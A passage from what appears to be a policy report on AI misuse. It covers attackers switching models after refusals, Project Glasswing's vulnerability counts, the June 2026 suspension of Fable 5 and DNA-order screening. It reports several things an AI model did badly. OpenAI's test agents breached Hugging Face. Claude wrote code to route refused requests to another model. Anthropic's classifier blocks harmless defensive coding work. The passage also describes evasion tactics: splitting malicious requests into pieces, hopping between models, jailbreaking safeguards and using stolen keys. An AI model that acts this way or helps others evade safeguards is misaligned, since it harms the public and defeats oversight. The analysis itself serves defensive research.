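Many attackers need none of these routes, because they can change the request instead. Anthropic describes an Iranian developer of malware and phishing pages whose openly malicious requests Claude refused nine times out of ten. The developer got around the safeguards some of the time by breaking the work into small pieces, which Claude refused less consistently. In another case, a propagandist in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants. Claude refused, and the propagandist settled for claims attributed to anonymous sources. Neither case is displacement, since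 both users stayed with Claude.

### Using several models at once

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that more and more of the groups it disrupted appeared to be using several AI models. Some may have turned to other models after being blocked, but people also use several models because each is good at a different job. For example, a company in China that ran more than 20 deceptive dating apps had Claude play the fake partners in about 2.36 million messages over two weeks. It used a smaller model from another developer to suggest replies for its paid human workers, and a third model to make profile pictures. Anthropic, which found the network, does not report that a refusal led the company to divide the work this way.

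A Russian propaganda operation that OpenAI calls "Stop News" probably also used more than one company's AI. Its operators had ChatGPT write a script, cut it into two-sentence pieces and turn each piece into a prompt, apparently for another company's video generator. OpenAI couldn't confirm which one. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that a Chinese hacking group used Gemini and other AI tools to collect information about people in Pakistan. The former Boko Haram members whom Antonia Juelich interviewed also recalled using several companies' systems. None of these accounts shows that users switched models because one refused them.

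Two of Anthropic's cases involve models that the users ran themselves. A defence researcher in China used Claude to build software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences, and connected the software to a model on an internal network. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The finished system runs entirely on local models. Anthropic's ban on the consultant ended Claude's help with the design but could not affect the system already in use.

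In both cases Claude did much of the engineering, even though the builder could run a local model. The local models were perhaps good enough to operate the finished software but not to write it, though the builders may also have chosen Claude for convenience. Anthropic doesn't name the local models.

Attackers who already use several models can switch more easily when one blocks them. Someone with accounts at three companies can paste a refused request into another company's model, whereas someone who has only used one chatbot has to find an alternative, pay for it and learn how it behaves. A rise in the use of several models is therefore a reason to expect more displacement, but it doesn't show how much has already happened.

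### What people did after a block

The clearest case of a safeguard causing users to switch models involves a company that wanted to copy a model, not attack anyone. Zhipu, the Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai, tried to train its own model to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. Fable's safeguards made its answers less useful, and Zhipu gave up on it. Anthropic says that Zhipu's employees then moved to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. They used the other company's model to solve hacking challenges and the older Claude model mainly to grade the answers.

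Unlike most other cases, this one includes a block, a switch and a stated reason for the switch. It suggests that a company's strict safeguards do little against a well-resourced user while a close competitor has weaker ones. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its safeguards are stronger, and it has published no evidence of how it learned the employees' reasons.

Switching models can take little effort, as the platform that gave life scientists covert access to Claude shows. Its developer knew that some of the scientists disliked Claude's refusals and built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests that Claude refused. After Anthropic's ban, the developer extended the fallback and tested it by sending the service questions that Claude normally rejects, counting the test as failed if any reached Claude. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote much of the code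 because the developer presented it as a fix for excessive refusals.

The scientists who used the platform needed no skill to switch models, because one developer had handled the switching for dozens of them. They might not have known which model answered them. Anthropic doesn't report how useful the other models' answers were. But a similar service for people who meant harm would undermine the assumption that novices are the easiest attackers to stop.

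Two propaganda cases are consistent with displacement, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says when the people behind them first used Claude. OpenAI shut down an influence operation it called "A2Z" in 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic exposed an operation linked to the same people. OpenAI made the connection after reading Anthropic's report and calls it a striking example of hopping between models. In the other case, OpenAI told Anthropic about users who had come back to OpenAI's platform after earlier enforcement, and the tip led Anthropic to an account producing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics in batches of 50. If the people behind these operations were already using Claude before OpenAI acted, the ban may have changed very little about what they did there.

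People who are refused may also go back to methods that need no AI. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who, in mid-October 2025, asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report clearly about the same campaign. OpenAI found posts online that matched the report, including a distinctive hashtag and several memes. The posts did not appear to come from OpenAI's models.

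The refusal evidently didn't stop the campaign, but it is unclear what replaced ChatGPT. The user had already drafted a six-part plan, and the progress report broadly followed it. The user claimed that 300 people in one province worked on such operations, and that teams there had experimented with open-weight models including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not verify these claims. An organisation with that many staff might not need a substitute for the planning help.

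Some people who are blocked may settle for weaker help, as the bird flu researcher in the previous section perhaps did. Anthropic estimates that one of its more capable models would have helped that researcher substantially more. Measuring displacement as a share of attackers misses cases like this because help is counted as all or nothing. Suppose that in the earlier invented example, every blocked attacker moves to a model that gives half the uplift. The control that blocks 80% would then reduce harm by 24%, the same as if half of the blocked attackers had found equivalent help and the rest had found none.

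After a ban, the simplest response is often to open another account. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using to copy Claude's reasoning, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Someone producing fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to avoid limits and detection. "Stop News" returned to ChatGPT after OpenAI banned it in 2024, but made far fewer images. The French government agency VIGINUM also saw a sharp fall in the operation's AI-generated images after OpenAI and Meta published reports about it. Exposure may therefore have changed the group's methods without stopping it.

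### Stolen and resold access

Criminals steal access to hosted models on a large scale and sell it through brokers. Some buyers run reseller services that replace each stolen key when it stops working. Banned users can regain access through this trade, but much of the demand is unrelated to bans.

The affiliates of the ShinyHunters criminal group who used a stolen key for about three weeks moved their own work onto AI keys they found when they broke into companies. Anthropic lists three benefits for the thief: the keys can be sold, someone else pays for the computing, and the activity appears to come from the legitimate customer. All three would attract even a criminal whom no company had ever blocked, so a count of stolen keys would greatly overstate how often blocking displaces attackers.

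Stealing access to ordinary models also doesn't necessarily give an attacker access to restricted ones. One Russian-speaking criminal stole several providers' keys from an AI company and then attacked about thirty others in roughly four days. The criminal's stated goal was to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic says the criminal tried more than a dozen approaches and all of them failed.

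This case is the best published evidence that access limits can stop a capable, determined intruder. It is only one case, though, and a company is more likely to know about failed attempts than about a theft nobody noticed. The same person easily obtained keys to models already on the market, so the case supports withholding a model more than it supports banning users of a released one.

### Why an alternative may not be equivalent

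Some of the alternatives that criminals advertise still depend on commercial models. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that Xanthorox, which is sold on underground markets as a model of its own, relied on jailbroken commercial models and freely available software that connects a model to other tools. A customer who moved to Xanthorox after a ban would therefore still depend on the companies behind those models. If one of them fixed the jailbreak or closed the accounts, all Xanthorox customers could lose access to that company's model at once.

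The sellers of Xanthorox depended on a commercial provider, which suggests that an equally good model was hard to run without one. But Google's report covers the end of 2025, and open-weight models have improved a good deal since then. Altered versions without safeguards are also now easy to download. A similar service starting today could offer a much better model that no provider could switch off, so the finding may no longer hold.

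Buyers of resold access can also be cheated. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group claimed to sell cheap access to Claude, but Anthropic found that the group sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic login details. Resellers often save customers' conversations, and some sell them to AI developers as training data. An attacker who uses a reseller might therefore give strangers a record of the plan.

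Even a user who switches to a well-known competitor may still be using the original model. Anthropic says that Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and showed the customers Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them. It also says DeepSeek did something similar with selected users of coding tools. A person who left Claude for either service could therefore have remained subject to Claude's safeguards and monitoring. This doesn't apply to someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer.

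Attackers' choices suggest that many still prefer the leading hosted models. The biology platform kept using Claude for questions that Claude would answer, even after building a way to send the others elsewhere. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a Chinese hacking group that used Gemini several days a week, although Gemini refused its attempts to create prohibited tools. It also found malware, which it named HONESTCUE, that requests part of its code from Gemini each time it runs. Google can block those requests, so the malware's author accepted a considerable weakness in exchange for convenience.

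All of this evidence has the same bias, because a company can see users who stay after a refusal or come back after a ban but usually can't see those who leave for good. If half of the people Google refused had moved permanently to open-weight models, Google's records would still consist mostly of people who kept using Gemini. Company reports are therefore likely to understate how many people switch completely, particularly people careful enough to leave no link between their accounts.

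### Who is most likely to switch

Displacement probably varies too much between attackers for one figure to be useful, most obviously because they differ in skill and money. Alibaba could lose thousands of accounts and carry on, and a government department with hundreds of staff can do many tasks without AI. A lone novice can do neither, and may not be able to run a large open-weight model. But resellers and platforms like the one for life scientists reduce this difference, because the customer needs only money and a contact. Whether novices can switch may depend less on their ability than on whether someone sells them a service they can trust.

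The gap between the blocked model and the next best option also matters. In its 2025 cases involving hackers, OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given them capabilities they couldn't have got from public sources. Almost any other model, or perhaps a search engine, would do for such users, so displacement would be high, but the uplift the block was meant to prevent would be small. For a task that only the newest models can do, displacement should be much lower until competitors or open-weight developers catch up, which on current estimates of the open-weight lag takes months.

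Displacement also depends on how many companies apply the same control. Zhipu could switch from Fable because another leading model was easier to exploit. If every leading developer had equally strong safeguards, Zhipu would have had to use a weaker model or find a new way around the safeguards. A displacement rate measured when one company tightens its rules would therefore overestimate displacement under an industry-wide rule, which is one reason not to apply the cases above directly to mandatory controls.

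The consequences of failure are harder to assess. A bad answer from a weaker model does almost no harm to a propagandist. OpenAI found videos from the Takaichi campaign on one YouTube channel, which had kept posting even though none of them had more than four views by late November. A small group trying to grow a virus might lose months to a wrong instruction or infect its own members, and might not have the training to recognise the mistake. Because of these risks, and because every new provider or reseller is someone else who might report it, such a group has good reason to be wary of an unfamiliar model.

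An untrained group planning a biological attack may be far more determined than a fraudster or propagandist, and may keep searching for help or wait for a better open-weight model. The published cases mostly involve propaganda, fraud, espionage, theft and model copying, where mistakes have few consequences and people can try again quickly. They probably make it look easier than it is for such a group to find good enough help. They could be a better guide to how easily a professional with laboratory experience could find it, since a professional can spot and correct wrong answers.

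### How to measure displacement

Companies could begin to measure how many blocked attackers move elsewhere by comparing records of the people they ban. Suppose company A bans 200 groups, and company B later recognises 60 of them among its users. If 45 of those already had accounts with B before the ban, only 15 are newcomers. The share that moved would be 30% if all 60 are counted, but 7.5% if only the newcomers are. Either figure could be wrong, because some of the 45 may have moved the blocked work to B, and some of the 15 might have joined anyway. B would have to check whether each group began asking for the kind of help A had refused soon after A's ban, and whether it got that help. Even then, the result would leave out groups that B failed to recognise and those that moved to open-weight models.

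A cruder method would not require identifying anyone. When one company tightens its biological safeguards, the others could count the requests their own filters flag in the following weeks. A sharp rise at several companies would suggest that people were taking refused questions elsewhere. Most of those people would probably be legitimate researchers, though, and their behaviour might be a poor guide to that of attackers.

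Experiments could show how displacement varies with skill. Researchers could give novices and trained biologists the same harmless stand-in task, have their first model refuse to help, and give them a fixed budget to find an alternative. They would record how many found one, how long it took and how much worse the work was. Participants would not have an attacker's fear of arrest or commitment to a cause, so the experiment would be a better measure of ability to switch than of willingness.

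AI companies have no record of how people use privately run models, so evidence about that use has to come from the attackers themselves. Investigators who seize computers after an arrest could record which models were on them, which services the suspect had tried, and whether each switch followed a refusal. Researchers who interview former members of armed groups, as Juelich did, could ask about the same things. The samples would be small, and the seized computers would all belong to people who had been caught.

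## How far has preparation reduced the danger in computer security?

The largest public test of preparation against a new AI capability has been in computer security. In April 2026, Anthropic began giving selected defenders a model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws, so they could repair them before attackers had a similar model. Seven months later, there are detailed counts of flaws found and repaired and some data on how soon attackers use a flaw, but very little evidence about whether this work has prevented attacks.

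### From a flaw to an installed repair

Someone has to find a software flaw, or vulnerability, confirm it is real and report it to the program's maintainers. The maintainers then write and release a fix, called a patch. Everyone who runs the program has to install the patch, because attackers can still use the flaw against anyone who hasn't. Some attackers will get in before a patch exists, so defenders also need to detect and contain intruders.

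Finding flaws used to be the slowest step in securing software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026, the later steps now cause the delay, because people still have to reproduce each finding, judge how serious it is, write a report and design a patch. The volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software were already coping with large numbers of poor bug reports written by AI, and some asked Anthropic to send its findings more slowly.

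To give users time to update, researchers customarily wait 90 days after finding a flaw before they publish it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Until they publish, outsiders can't check most claims about the flaws a model has found.

### What Project Glasswing found and repaired

Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing on 7 April and gave its partners Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. About 50 organisations took part at first. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in over 15 countries, including organisations in power, water and health care. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

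In the first month or so, the original partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Companies with large engineering teams can evidently patch flaws in their own code quickly. But Anthropic did not give the total number of these 10,000 flaws that the partners had repaired.

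The record for open-source software is more complete. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws that Mythos Preview and its other models have found in such software. The table gives the figures for flaws of every severity as of 2 November 2026.

| Step | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it as real | 6,009 |
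| Anthropic reported it to the maintainers | 5,087 |
| The maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| The maintainers released a patch | 629 |
| Users installed the patch | No count |

Maintainers had released patches for 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them, and for under 2% of everything the models flagged. Many findings had not reached the maintainers. The security firms had reviewed only about one in six, and Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many of the flaws they confirmed. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without outside review, in some cases at the maintainers' request. Skipping review gets reports out sooner but leaves the maintainers to weed out false alarms.

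In May, Anthropic said that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. The true average is probably longer, because the project was then only about six weeks old and the figure mostly covered quick patches. Only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then had been patched.

Claude Security, another Anthropic product, led to more patches in less time. It lets companies scan their own code with a model available to any business customer, and customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. These flaws may have been less serious or easier to fix than the ones Mythos Preview found, and Anthropic attributes much of the difference in speed to companies repairing their own code. Still, a defender with staff and a good public model may fix more flaws than one with a better model and nobody to write the patches.

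OpenAI has also split access for cyber work. Its September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra describes a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests and a programme, Daybreak, through which it plans to widen access and loosen those safeguards. Glasswing is older and has a more detailed public record, so most public information about repairs comes from Anthropic.

### What outsiders found when they checked

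The security technologist Schneier (2026) criticized Anthropic's figures almost immediately. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he objected that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that the company was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic says it withholds the details because publishing an unpatched flaw would put users at risk. That is a good reason for delay, but it weakens as the 90-day periods run out.

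*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the dashboard with Anthropic's ledger of individual findings. About five months into the project, the dashboard reported 421 patches, but the ledger marked only 202 findings as fixed. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but anyone can repeat his counts.

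He also found that Claude had overrated the flaws' severity. Among flaws with both ratings in the ledger, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers had patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings, more than the ledger listed as fixed. Five findings in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, yielded one real vulnerability.

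Anthropic reports that 94% of the findings reviewed by outside firms were real, and the evidence above does not disprove that. But the company counts a flaw as real even if someone else had already reported it or the maintainers see no reason to fix it, so a finding can be correct and still be of no use to a defender.

When Garrity checked the ledger, it listed about 2,300 flaws that Anthropic had reported and not withdrawn. Many of the 5,087 reports on the November dashboard may therefore be only a couple of months old, too recent to expect patches for all of them. But even if all 629 patches fixed flaws on the earlier list, maintainers would have patched only about 27% of that list.

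Over those two months or so, the number of possible flaws rose by almost 12,000 and the number of patches by 208. At that rate, maintainers would need about three and a half years to patch the remaining reported flaws. Attackers will almost certainly have comparable models by then. The real patching rate is probably somewhat higher, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and Anthropic may miss the fix.

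Defenders' head start was shorter than the customary 90 days between finding a flaw and publishing it. Anthropic released Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after Glasswing began. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against cyber misuse, so its release did not simply give attackers the same capability, but the plan then depended on those safeguards as well as the head start.

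### How soon attackers use a flaw

Most patches prevent no attack, because attackers never exploit most flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists 495 published flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026, equal to about 1.4% of the number of flaws published in that period.

| First evidence of exploitation | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
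| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days later | 75 | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days later | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year later | 148 | 30% |

For the first group, only a repair made before anybody published the flaw would have helped. A model like Mythos could be most valuable here, if it finds the flaw before an attacker does and the maintainers act on the report. For the 61% in the last two groups, defenders had at least a month's notice. Where a patch existed, installing it promptly would have protected them, whichever AI model had found the flaw. These figures are shares of flaws. The shares of victims or damage might be quite different, because one flaw in a popular product can expose thousands of organisations.

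The trends are mixed. The median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. But the share of flaws that attackers exploited on or before the day of publication also fell, from 29% to 23%, and the number exploited within a month was roughly 200, about the same as in 2024 and 2025. Published flaws increased by 45% over the previous half-year, while newly exploited flaws increased by 10%.

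This may be a sign that preparation is working, since defenders are learning of many more flaws and attackers aren't exploiting many more. But attackers may already have had as many flaws as they could use. It is also too early to tell, because evidence of exploitation often takes months to appear. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) found that AI mostly added to attackers' existing methods in the same period, which suggests that defenders had not yet faced the kind of attack Glasswing is supposed to prepare them for.

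Exploitation of serious flaws was already rising before Glasswing. Among newly published flaws with a severity score of at least 7 out of 10, Rapid7 (2026), a security company, counted 146 that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before. A further rise in 2026 would therefore not show that Glasswing had failed, and a levelling off could have several other causes.

For Glasswing, VulnCheck had traced 126 published flaws to Anthropic's findings by the middle of the year. Attackers had exploited one of them, a flaw in the publishing platform Ghost that lets an outsider read a site's database. Across a wider set of 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general.

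At that 1.3% rate, a rough guess is that attackers would eventually have used about eight of the 629 flaws that maintainers have patched. The true figure could be several times higher, because many of the 1,061 flaws were published only recently and attackers may still turn to them. Models that can write working attacks may also make it worthwhile to exploit flaws that attackers used to ignore. The patches don't yet protect organisations that haven't installed them.

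It is even harder to infer the risk of catastrophe from data on exploited flaws. A third of the exploited flaws on VulnCheck's list were in content management systems, the software behind ordinary websites, many of them in WordPress add-ons. An attacker who wants to cut off a city's power would look for different flaws. VulnCheck judges the effect of AI on exploitation so far to be "real but modest", and thinks that access to advanced models is currently more likely to help defenders. Its data cover everyday crime and espionage, so they support that judgement much better for those activities than for catastrophic misuse.

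### When repair comes too late

Attackers were using almost a quarter of the exploited flaws by the day the flaws were published, so defenders can't rely on patches alone. Anthropic's May update recommends measures that work even when a patch is late, such as safer default settings, multi-factor authentication and detailed network logs. It also gives the clearest example of an attack prevented through Glasswing. Mythos Preview helped a partner bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This is a single case that Anthropic chose to publish, and it involved fraud rather than a software flaw.

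The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 gives some idea of how long detection and containment can take, although the attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was testing, not people misusing AI. OpenAI's technical report and later press coverage date the attack to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, so it had noticed within five days of the start. OpenAI found only on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them.

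Both companies employ skilled engineers, and OpenAI could examine the agents' activity directly. A water company facing an unknown attacker would have neither advantage. But OpenAI may not have been looking for an attack from within its own tests, whereas a security team expects attacks from outsiders. One incident can't establish a typical response time, but it shows that a response can take nine days even at a leading AI company. The criminals described earlier, who took login tokens for more than 40 companies' systems, needed only about 34 hours.

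### Hospitals, water companies and others who patch slowly

The organisations that most need protection are often the least able to act on a list of flaws. A hospital may depend on equipment it can't easily take out of service for an update, and a small water company may have no security staff. Glasswing reaches them mainly through their suppliers. A supplier's patch can benefit every customer, but each customer still has to install it.

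In August 2026, 116 companies and other bodies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed an open letter on cyber defence. According to OODA Loop, they asked for a coordinated government effort to fund it and make it easier for under-resourced services, such as hospitals and water treatment plants, to obtain. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* reports that the signatories believed organisations had only months to prepare. Several signatories sell AI models or security products, and their warning is not based on any measurement of how well such organisations are defended.

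The evidence lacks data on how long different types of organisation take to install a patch after its release. Anthropic's dashboard stops at the patch's release, and VulnCheck measures only when attackers act. The United States' cybersecurity agency, CISA, now recommends installing some patches within three days where the danger is greatest, for example when attackers are already using the flaw, but its directive is for federal agencies. Without data on installation, nobody can say how many hospitals come close to that, or whether any have become harder to attack since April.

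If they haven't, publishing thousands of flaws could leave them worse off for a time, because attackers can learn what to try from the same announcements that defenders use to decide what to fix. Anthropic acknowledges this danger and describes the present as an interim period in which people discover flaws quickly but patch them slowly.

### The suspension of June 2026

In June 2026 the United States government interrupted access to Anthropic's newest models. Researchers can use such an interruption as a natural experiment, comparing what happened before, during and after it. If the models helped defenders or attackers, repairs or attacks might have changed while access was interrupted.

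The suspension began on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time that day, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The 13 June date comes from commentary published the next day, such as a blog post by Willison (2026) that quotes the statement. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the two models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

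The suspension ended in stages. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. It also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that worries about Chinese access to Mythos and a call from Amazon's chief executive also contributed. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026)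 in Fortune.

Security experts objected within days, and nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) lists executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos among the signatories, and reports their argument that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. SC Media reports that they also argued Mythos-class models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely so. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, said the findings involved prompts for defensive work.

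Anthropic's own tests supported that last point. Several less capable models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable 5, and every model the company tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the suspension denied attackers very little of the help described in Amazon's report.

But the same fact weakens the critics' other argument. If other models could do this work equally well, defenders could use them too, and losing Fable 5 for two and a half weeks should have done little more than inconvenience them. To show that the suspension seriously harmed defenders, the critics would need to identify tasks at which the suspended models were clearly better. Such tasks may well exist, since Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. But only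 a small number of Glasswing partners had Mythos 5, and they had had it for three days when it was suspended.

No known study has measured the effect of either preparation or release controls in computer security. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, one critic warned that a blunt restriction could slow patching and push people towards less transparent workarounds.

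The suspension would have been a poor experiment in any case, partly because many defenders kept a similar tool. Techzine, citing Bloomberg, reports that some Glasswing members could still use Mythos Preview, and Outlook Business names Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos as members that kept access. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been invited to join Glasswing but learned on the day of the order that it would not get access.

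The records are also too coarse. Anthropic did not update its ledger between late May and late summer, and then added findings in bulk, so it is impossible to tell from the ledger whether repairs slowed in June. VulnCheck's figures could reveal only large changes. At the average rate for the half-year, attackers would have begun exploiting about 50 flaws during the suspension, but chance alone could easily have produced anything from 36 to 64. Any harm from delayed patching would also have taken time to appear, since the median gap between publication and exploitation was 80 days.

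The suspension has ended, but the new classifier that Anthropic trained to satisfy the government still hampers defenders. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and sends them to the older Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's filters to refuse many requests that it knew were probably harmless, on the grounds that a wide margin makes jailbreaks less dangerous. People who look for flaws in order to fix them are the most likely to have such requests refused.

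Vetting is supposed to reduce this drawback. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals use its models without some of the filters, and the company plans to give many more organisations Mythos-class capabilities for specific defensive tasks. But in June, Glasswing had only about 200 members, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools.

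## How far can preparation limit a biological attack?

Biological defences are harder to test than software patches because researchers can't release a dangerous virus to test a city's response. They have tested one defence, the screening of DNA orders, fairly directly. The evidence on most others comes from natural epidemics, mainly COVID-19, and from models of how those epidemics might have gone differently.

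### Screening DNA orders

A bioengineering researcher writing in War on the Rocks, an online security journal, calls DNA synthesis the clearest point to intervene. Laboratories everywhere buy the cells and enzymes needed for work with viruses, so those purchases reveal little, but a DNA sequence can point to a particular virus. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, points out that an order also shows who wants the DNA.

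Suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and staff review close matches. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* adds that they check the customer's identity and institution, and whether the stated purpose is plausible. The database comparison works only if a dangerous sequence resembles something in the databases, and AI protein-design tools can reduce that resemblance.

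In 2023, researchers led by Microsoft began testing whether DNA companies' screening would catch AI-altered toxins, starting with ricin. They sent altered versions to four companies, and nearly all the versions passed the screening, according to The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The full study, published in *Science* in October 2025, used roughly 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*.

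Horvitz's *The Paraphrase Project* reports that the screening tools could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences. His team and the toolmakers then corrected the software. The *Science* paper reports that the corrected tools caught an average of about 97% of the designs most likely to have kept their harmful function.

The remaining 3% of designs may escape screening but not work, so 3% is not an attacker's chance of success. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* notes that the team made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. But an attacker can try more than once. If ten different designs each had an independent 3% chance of passing, there would be a 26% chance that at least one did. The other nine or so would each raise an alarm, so much depends on whether suppliers investigate refused orders and tell one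 another about them.

In July 2026, many of the same researchers published a harder test, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), which checked whether the corrected tools still recognised the designs from short pieces. Two of the four tools did so robustly with pieces as short as about 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous pieces and one raised too many false alarms, though newer versions of both did better. At 50 nucleotides, the four tools scored between roughly 0.5 and 0.8, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

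Wittmann and colleagues used only designs that at least three of the four tools had already flagged at full length. Their test therefore measures whether the tools still flag those designs when the sequences are shorter, and provides little evidence about the designs the tools had missed. Several coauthors work for companies that sell DNA or screening software, so they know the tools well but have an interest in the result.

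A separate laboratory study of harmless proteins suggests that current design tools may not be able to make a working protein that looks different enough to escape the corrected software. Wittmann and colleagues expect the software's advantage to shrink as the tools improve. Software that could instead predict what a sequence does is not yet ready for use.

Real attackers have rarely tested screening. Twist Bioscience, a large DNA supplier, told NPR that it had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years. James Diggans, its head of biosecurity, thinks the number of people attempting misuse may be close to zero. The small number of referrals fits the low rates of attempts in Righetti's model, but it could also mean that screening deters people before they order, or that a few orders went unnoticed.

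### Who screens, and what the law requires

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that Diggans chairs, commits its members to screening. It has long estimated that they account for about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity, which is not the same as 80% of suppliers.

If the estimate is right and every member catches 97% of dangerous orders, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would have a 78% chance of being caught. One who knew which suppliers do not screen could avoid the check. Screening can therefore cause displacement too, since a supplier that refuses an order may only send the customer elsewhere. A well-equipped group could also make DNA in its own laboratory, though this would be more expensive and difficult. The War on the Rocks researcher suggests export controls on synthesis machines if countries fail to set up screening programmes.

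The US government has relied mainly on conditions attached to research funding. In its 2024 framework, it asks companies that supply federally funded researchers to detect dangerous sequences of 200 nucleotides or more, with a target of lowering that minimum to 50 in October 2026. In May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace the framework, but Wittmann and colleagues still used it as their benchmark in July 2026. Former heads of military departments and chief executives of the largest AI companies have signed an open letter asking for a law requiring screening and record-keeping.

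Britain, New Zealand and the European Union have also put forward guidance or legislation, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*. Governments have hesitated partly because a country that regulates first puts its suppliers at a disadvantage. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes one answer, a free automated screening service that keeps customers' orders private. Its developers think screening may prevent widespread access to pandemic agents for many years before better protein design gradually undermines it.

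IFP counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on these preparations. If that count is right, a modest amount of money could enlarge the field considerably. However, IFP is campaigning for such work and has no estimate of how many attacks the work would stop.

### Noticing an outbreak

Once a biological attack has begun, health officials have to notice that something unusual is happening, identify it and decide to act. Doctors who see a cluster of strange cases may be the first to notice. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, argues that public health systems often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread. It recommends monitoring wastewater and air and making wider use of metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and so can reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for. These methods could save time, but the Belfer Center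 does not measure how much.

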